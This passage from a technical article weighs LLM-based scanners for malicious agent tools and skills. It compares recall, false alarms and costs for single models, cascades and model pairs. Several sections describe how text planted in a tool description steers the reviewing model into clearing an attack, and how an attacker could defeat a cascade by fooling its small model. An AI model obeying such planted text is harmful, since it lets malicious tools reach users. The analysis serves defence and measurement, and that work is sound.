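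Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, of which 1% are malicious. The table applies three pairs of rates that Yang and colleagues measured on SkillTrustBench. They measured these rates on skills rather than tool descriptions, and their lab built both the benchmark and the scanner.

| Base model | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
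| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.997 | 0.066 | 99.7 | 656 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.964 | 0.012 | 96.4 | 119 | 45% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.990 | 0.187 | 99.0 | 1,848 | 5% |

GPT 5.5 misses more malicious tools and raises more false alarms than Opus 4.6, so at these rates Opus 4.6 is the better choice however much harm a miss does. Opus 4.6 catches 3.33 more malicious tools than Gemini 3.5 Flash but raises 537 more false alarms. Its expected cost is lower than Gemini's if a miss costs more than 537 / 3.33 ≈ 161 human checks, or about $3,200 assuming $20 per check. A stolen private key could easily cost more than that, but a few needless tool calls would not.

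The figure of 161 is imprecise because it depends on small differences between small counts. A rough 95% range is 60 to 420.

It also assumes that people check a long list as carefully as a short one. With Opus 4.6, about seven in eight flags would be false. If tired checkers wrongly cleared 3.3% of the malicious tools on Opus 4.6's list and none on the shorter one, its extra catches would be lost.

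### Base rates

The rarer malicious tools are, the more false alarms a team has to check for each extra attack it catches:

**break-even harm, in human checks = (benign tools / malicious tools) × (difference in false-positive rate / difference in recall)**

For Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second fraction is about 1.63.

| Share of tools that are malicious | Break-even harm per miss |
|---|---|
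| 5.5% | 28 checks |
| 1 in 74 | 119 checks |
| 1% | 161 checks |
| 0.1% | 1,630 checks |

The first row uses the rate from the scan of 83 MCP servers. The second uses Ryan and colleagues' estimate that the Python registry PyPI has about 73 benign packages for each malicious one. They compared all recorded malicious packages with all packages on PyPI, so the share among new submissions could differ.

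### How much the rates depend on the test

A team shouldn't expect to see the SkillTrustBench rates in its own registry. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a language model that read skill files before anyone ran them flagged 80 of 91 malicious skills and 2 of 50 benign ones. At those rates, a reviewer of the same 10,000 tools would miss about 12 attacks and raise about 400 false alarms. It would miss more attacks than at Gemini 3.5 Flash's rates, and that difference is larger than the difference in misses between any two of the three models in the table.

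The harness can matter even more. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 42.85% and 53.68% on SkillTrustBench for other scanners based on language models or agents, which would mean 4,200 to 5,300 false alarms here. SkillSentry's rate was 4.15%, with a recall of 96.12%. It checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is disabled, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. Yang and colleagues call over-reporting the dominant failure of language models that audit code, and much of their prompt describes what the model should not report.

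### When text steers the reviewer

The recall figures on SkillTrustBench mostly reflect detection misses, so they are close to 1 − m. Multiplying them by 1 − i accounts for injected verdicts. The next table applies this adjustment and assumes that each human check costs $20 and each miss causes $10,000 of harm. It leaves out the cost of the review itself.

| Base model | No injected verdicts | i = 10% for Opus 4.6 only | i = 10% for all three |
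|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15,700 | $115,500 | $115,500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $38,300 | $38,300 | $134,700 |
| GPT 5.5 | $47,300 | $47,300 | $146,200 |

If attackers can steer all three models equally often, the ranking stays the same, though every option becomes much worse. If they can steer only Opus 4.6, it drops from first to last, falling behind Gemini 3.5 Flash once its i passes 2.3% and behind GPT 5.5 at about 3.2%. Above 3.3%, Opus 4.6 catches fewer attacks than Gemini 3.5 Flash and still raises more false alarms, so Gemini 3.5 Flash is the better choice however much harm each miss does.

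A difference of three percentage points in i is small compared with the range in earlier tests, where attack success against judges and code reviewers ran from about 5% for hand-written text to over 90% for adaptive attacks. So differences in i between these models could easily outweigh their differences in recall, but nobody has published i for any of the three.

### What a review costs

We assume that each review uses 2,000 input tokens, half for the harness's instructions and half for the metadata. An allowance of 1,000 tokens for metadata is generous for many tools, since Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 325 tokens for the definition of its command-line tool and 974 for its text editor on recent models. We also assume 100 tokens for the verdict and, if the model reasons, another 1,000 for the reasoning, which is about how many DeepSeek-R1 used per judgment when nobody was attacking it.

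The table uses list prices from autumn 2026, published by Anthropic, by Google and in OpenAI's *Pricing*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 reviews, verdict only | 10,000 reviews with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $5.20 | $17.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $18.75 | $56.25 |
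| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $50 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Not available | $300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $250 | $750 |

The verdict-only prices for the OpenAI and Google models apply only if the operator can switch reasoning off. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in January 2027. All three companies charge half price for batched requests that don't need an immediate answer, which would suit a registry that reviews overnight.

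Reasoning roughly triples the price, because all three companies bill it as output. But a single scan of a registry by GPT-6 Astra with reasoning still costs only as much as about 38 human checks at $20 each, while the difference in false alarms between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash amounted to 537 checks. Price is therefore a poor reason to choose a small model or switch reasoning off for a single scan.

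Price matters more for a proxy that reviews the same descriptions at every connection. Ten million reviews with reasoning would cost $7,500 with Haiku 5.5 and $750,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The operator can avoid most of this cost by storing each verdict and repeating the review only when the metadata changes. A scanner that lets the model explore a package's files would use far more tokens per item than the reviews in this example.

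### Four arrangements

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.6 can stand in for a small and a large model, although their sizes are unpublished and only their prices support the labels. The possible arrangements are:

- **One small model** reviews everything.
- **One large model** reviews everything.
- **A cascade** uses the small model first and passes doubtful cases to the large one.
- **A pair** uses two models from different families, and either can block a tool. Here the pair is Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi 2.6, which had a recall of 0.967 and a false-positive rate of 0.024.

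For the cascade, we assume that the small model blocks 78 of the 100 malicious tools, passes 20 to the large model and clears 2. Of the 9,900 benign tools, it blocks 0.5% and passes on 10%. We also assume that the large model performs at its usual rates, which is optimistic because doubtful cases are probably harder.

The last column assumes that every attacker includes text addressed to the reviewer. It also assumes that this text causes each model to miss 20% of the attacks it would otherwise catch, independently of the other model.

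| Arrangement | False alarms | Missed (of 100), no steering | Missed (of 100), with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 119 | 3.6 | 22.9 |
| One large model | 656 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Cascade | 115 | 2.1 | 24.8 |
| Pair, independent errors | 355 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

The pair looks best by far. Without steering, it misses fewer attacks than the large model and raises just over half as many false alarms. At $20 per check and $10,000 per miss, its expected cost would be about $8,300, compared with $15,700 for Opus 4.6 alone. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the two models' errors are independent.

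### Why two models may miss the same attack

An attack gets past the pair only if both models miss it:

**miss rate = m₁ × s**

Here m₁ is the first model's miss rate, and s is the chance that the second model misses an attack the first one missed. If errors are independent, s equals the second model's miss rate, m₂. The pair's miss rate is then 0.0359 × 0.0333 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 attacks out of the 100.

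Shared weaknesses make s larger than m₂. If s were 0.30, the pair would miss 1.1 attacks, nine times as many. If Gemini 3.5 Flash missed everything that Kimi 2.6 missed, the pair would miss 3.3, and the second model would add almost nothing except false alarms. With the costs above, the pair is cheaper than Opus 4.6 alone only if s is below about 0.24.

Some overlap is likely. If both models read only the description, neither can detect harm that is only in the tool's code. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public text, so they may accept the same excuses. Steering text that works on one model can also work on another. Maloyan and Namiot's transfer rates of 22% to 35% from open judges to commercial ones don't measure s directly, but they are close enough to 0.24 that it isn't safe to assume the pair has an advantage. An attacker who can test a description against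 both models could raise s further.

Scanners often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) ran five scanners on public agent skills and found 1,629 skills that two scanners flagged, but only 33 that all five did. The scanners may be catching different attacks or raising different false alarms. If the disagreements are false alarms, letting a single scanner block a skill would mostly create more work.

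### When the small model is confidently wrong

A cascade has a different weakness, which better large models can't fix. Its miss rate is:

**miss rate = c + p × M**

The small model confidently marks a share c of attacks as safe and passes a share p to the large model, which misses a share M of those it receives. Even if the large model were perfect, the overall miss rate couldn't fall below c.

An attacker who knows about the cascade only needs to make the small model confident that the tool is safe. Without steering, c was only 2% in the example. In the table, steering raised it to 21.6%. The large model then missed another 3.2 of the 16 attacks it received, so the cascade did worse than either model alone. If the attacker could steer the small model 90% of the time, c would be about 90%, and the large model would never see those attacks.

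Gandhi and colleagues found that their scanner failed in a similar way without any steering. Its static filters, which used fixed rules rather than a small model, labelled some harmful skills as safe before the stronger language model could read them and correct the mistake. The missed cases were mostly suspicious skills, insecure code and risky dependencies that lacked obvious signs of malice.

A safer cascade would choose which tools to send to the large model partly from facts that the description can't change, such as whether the publisher is new or whether the tool can send data outside the company. It could also let the small model block tools or send them to the large model, but never approve them. Most tools would then reach the large model, which would remove most of the savings.

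Those savings are small anyway. At the prices above, the example cascade would cost about $38 for 10,000 tools with Haiku 5.5 as the small model and Opus 5.5 as the large one, compared with $300 for Opus 5.5 alone. The $262 difference would pay for 13 human checks. A cascade makes more sense at a proxy, where users wait for the verdict. Even there, the large model could review the small model's clearances afterwards and withdraw a tool if necessary.

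### A test for candidate models

A team can measure m and i on its own candidates by extending the paired test for i.

1. Collect about 300 benign descriptions from several sources, including security tools and others with unusual but legitimate instructions. Keep some sources that nobody used to develop the harness, because no detector in *MaliciousSkillBench* combined high recall with few false alarms on new sources.
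2. Make a poisoned version of each description that differs only in the malicious part, so that writing style can't reveal the answer.
3. Prepare three versions of every description, benign and poisoned: one with no addition, one with neutral text and one with text of the same length addressed to the reviewer. The neutral version shows whether extra length alone changes the verdict. Yang and colleagues warn that embedded text may try to suppress a finding or end the scan early, so the additions should cover more than one aim.
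4. Review each version in the production harness with reasoning on and off, five times per setting. Shuffle the order and don't let the model see earlier verdicts.
5. Count unfinished reviews as flags, but report them separately.

The team can then estimate three rates for each setting:

- **m** is the share of poisoned descriptions with neutral text that the reviewer judges clean.
- **i** is the share of the poisoned descriptions flagged with neutral text that the reviewer judges clean when the text addresses it.
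- **The false-positive rate** is the share of benign descriptions with no addition that the reviewer flags.

The team should compare i with the rate at which verdicts change between identical runs. If a reviewer changes 3% of its "malicious" verdicts on a second run of the same text, a measured i of 4% is mostly noise. The team should also report how many attacks the reviewer caught only when the added text was present.

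Even with no injected verdicts, a team would need about 115 flagged descriptions to show that i is below 3.3%, the point at which Opus 4.6 lost its lead. Five runs on one description don't count as five toward that total, since the same weakness will probably affect all of them. A fixed set of additions gives only a lower estimate of i for attackers who can revise their text. A separate round, in which a tester sees each verdict and tries again, would give a more realistic figure.

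According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users can switch reasoning off on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 at all but the two highest effort settings, but they can't on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. On those two models, a team can compare low and high effort, although effort affects the whole response, not just the reasoning. Claude models may also skip reasoning on requests they treat as easy. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that each response reports the number of reasoning tokens, so a team can check whether the model reasoned and replace the assumed 1,000 tokens with its own average. The text of the reasoning is less useful for diagnosis because Anthropic returns at most a summary.

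The full test needs 18,000 reviews per model. At the prices and token counts above, these will cost about $9 for Haiku 5.5 and $180 for Sonnet 5.5, so writing good test descriptions will be the main expense.

The results can be put into the cost formula, where recall is (1 − m) × (1 − q × i) and q is the share of attackers who address the reviewer. Suppose reasoning lowers a model's m from 12% to 8% and its i from 9% to 4%, but raises its false-positive rate from 2% to 3%. If every attacker addresses the reviewer, recall rises from 80.1% to 88.3%. Among 10,000 tools, 100 of them malicious, the model catches 8.2 more attacks and raises 99 more false alarms, so humans check about 12 more false alarms for each extra attack caught.
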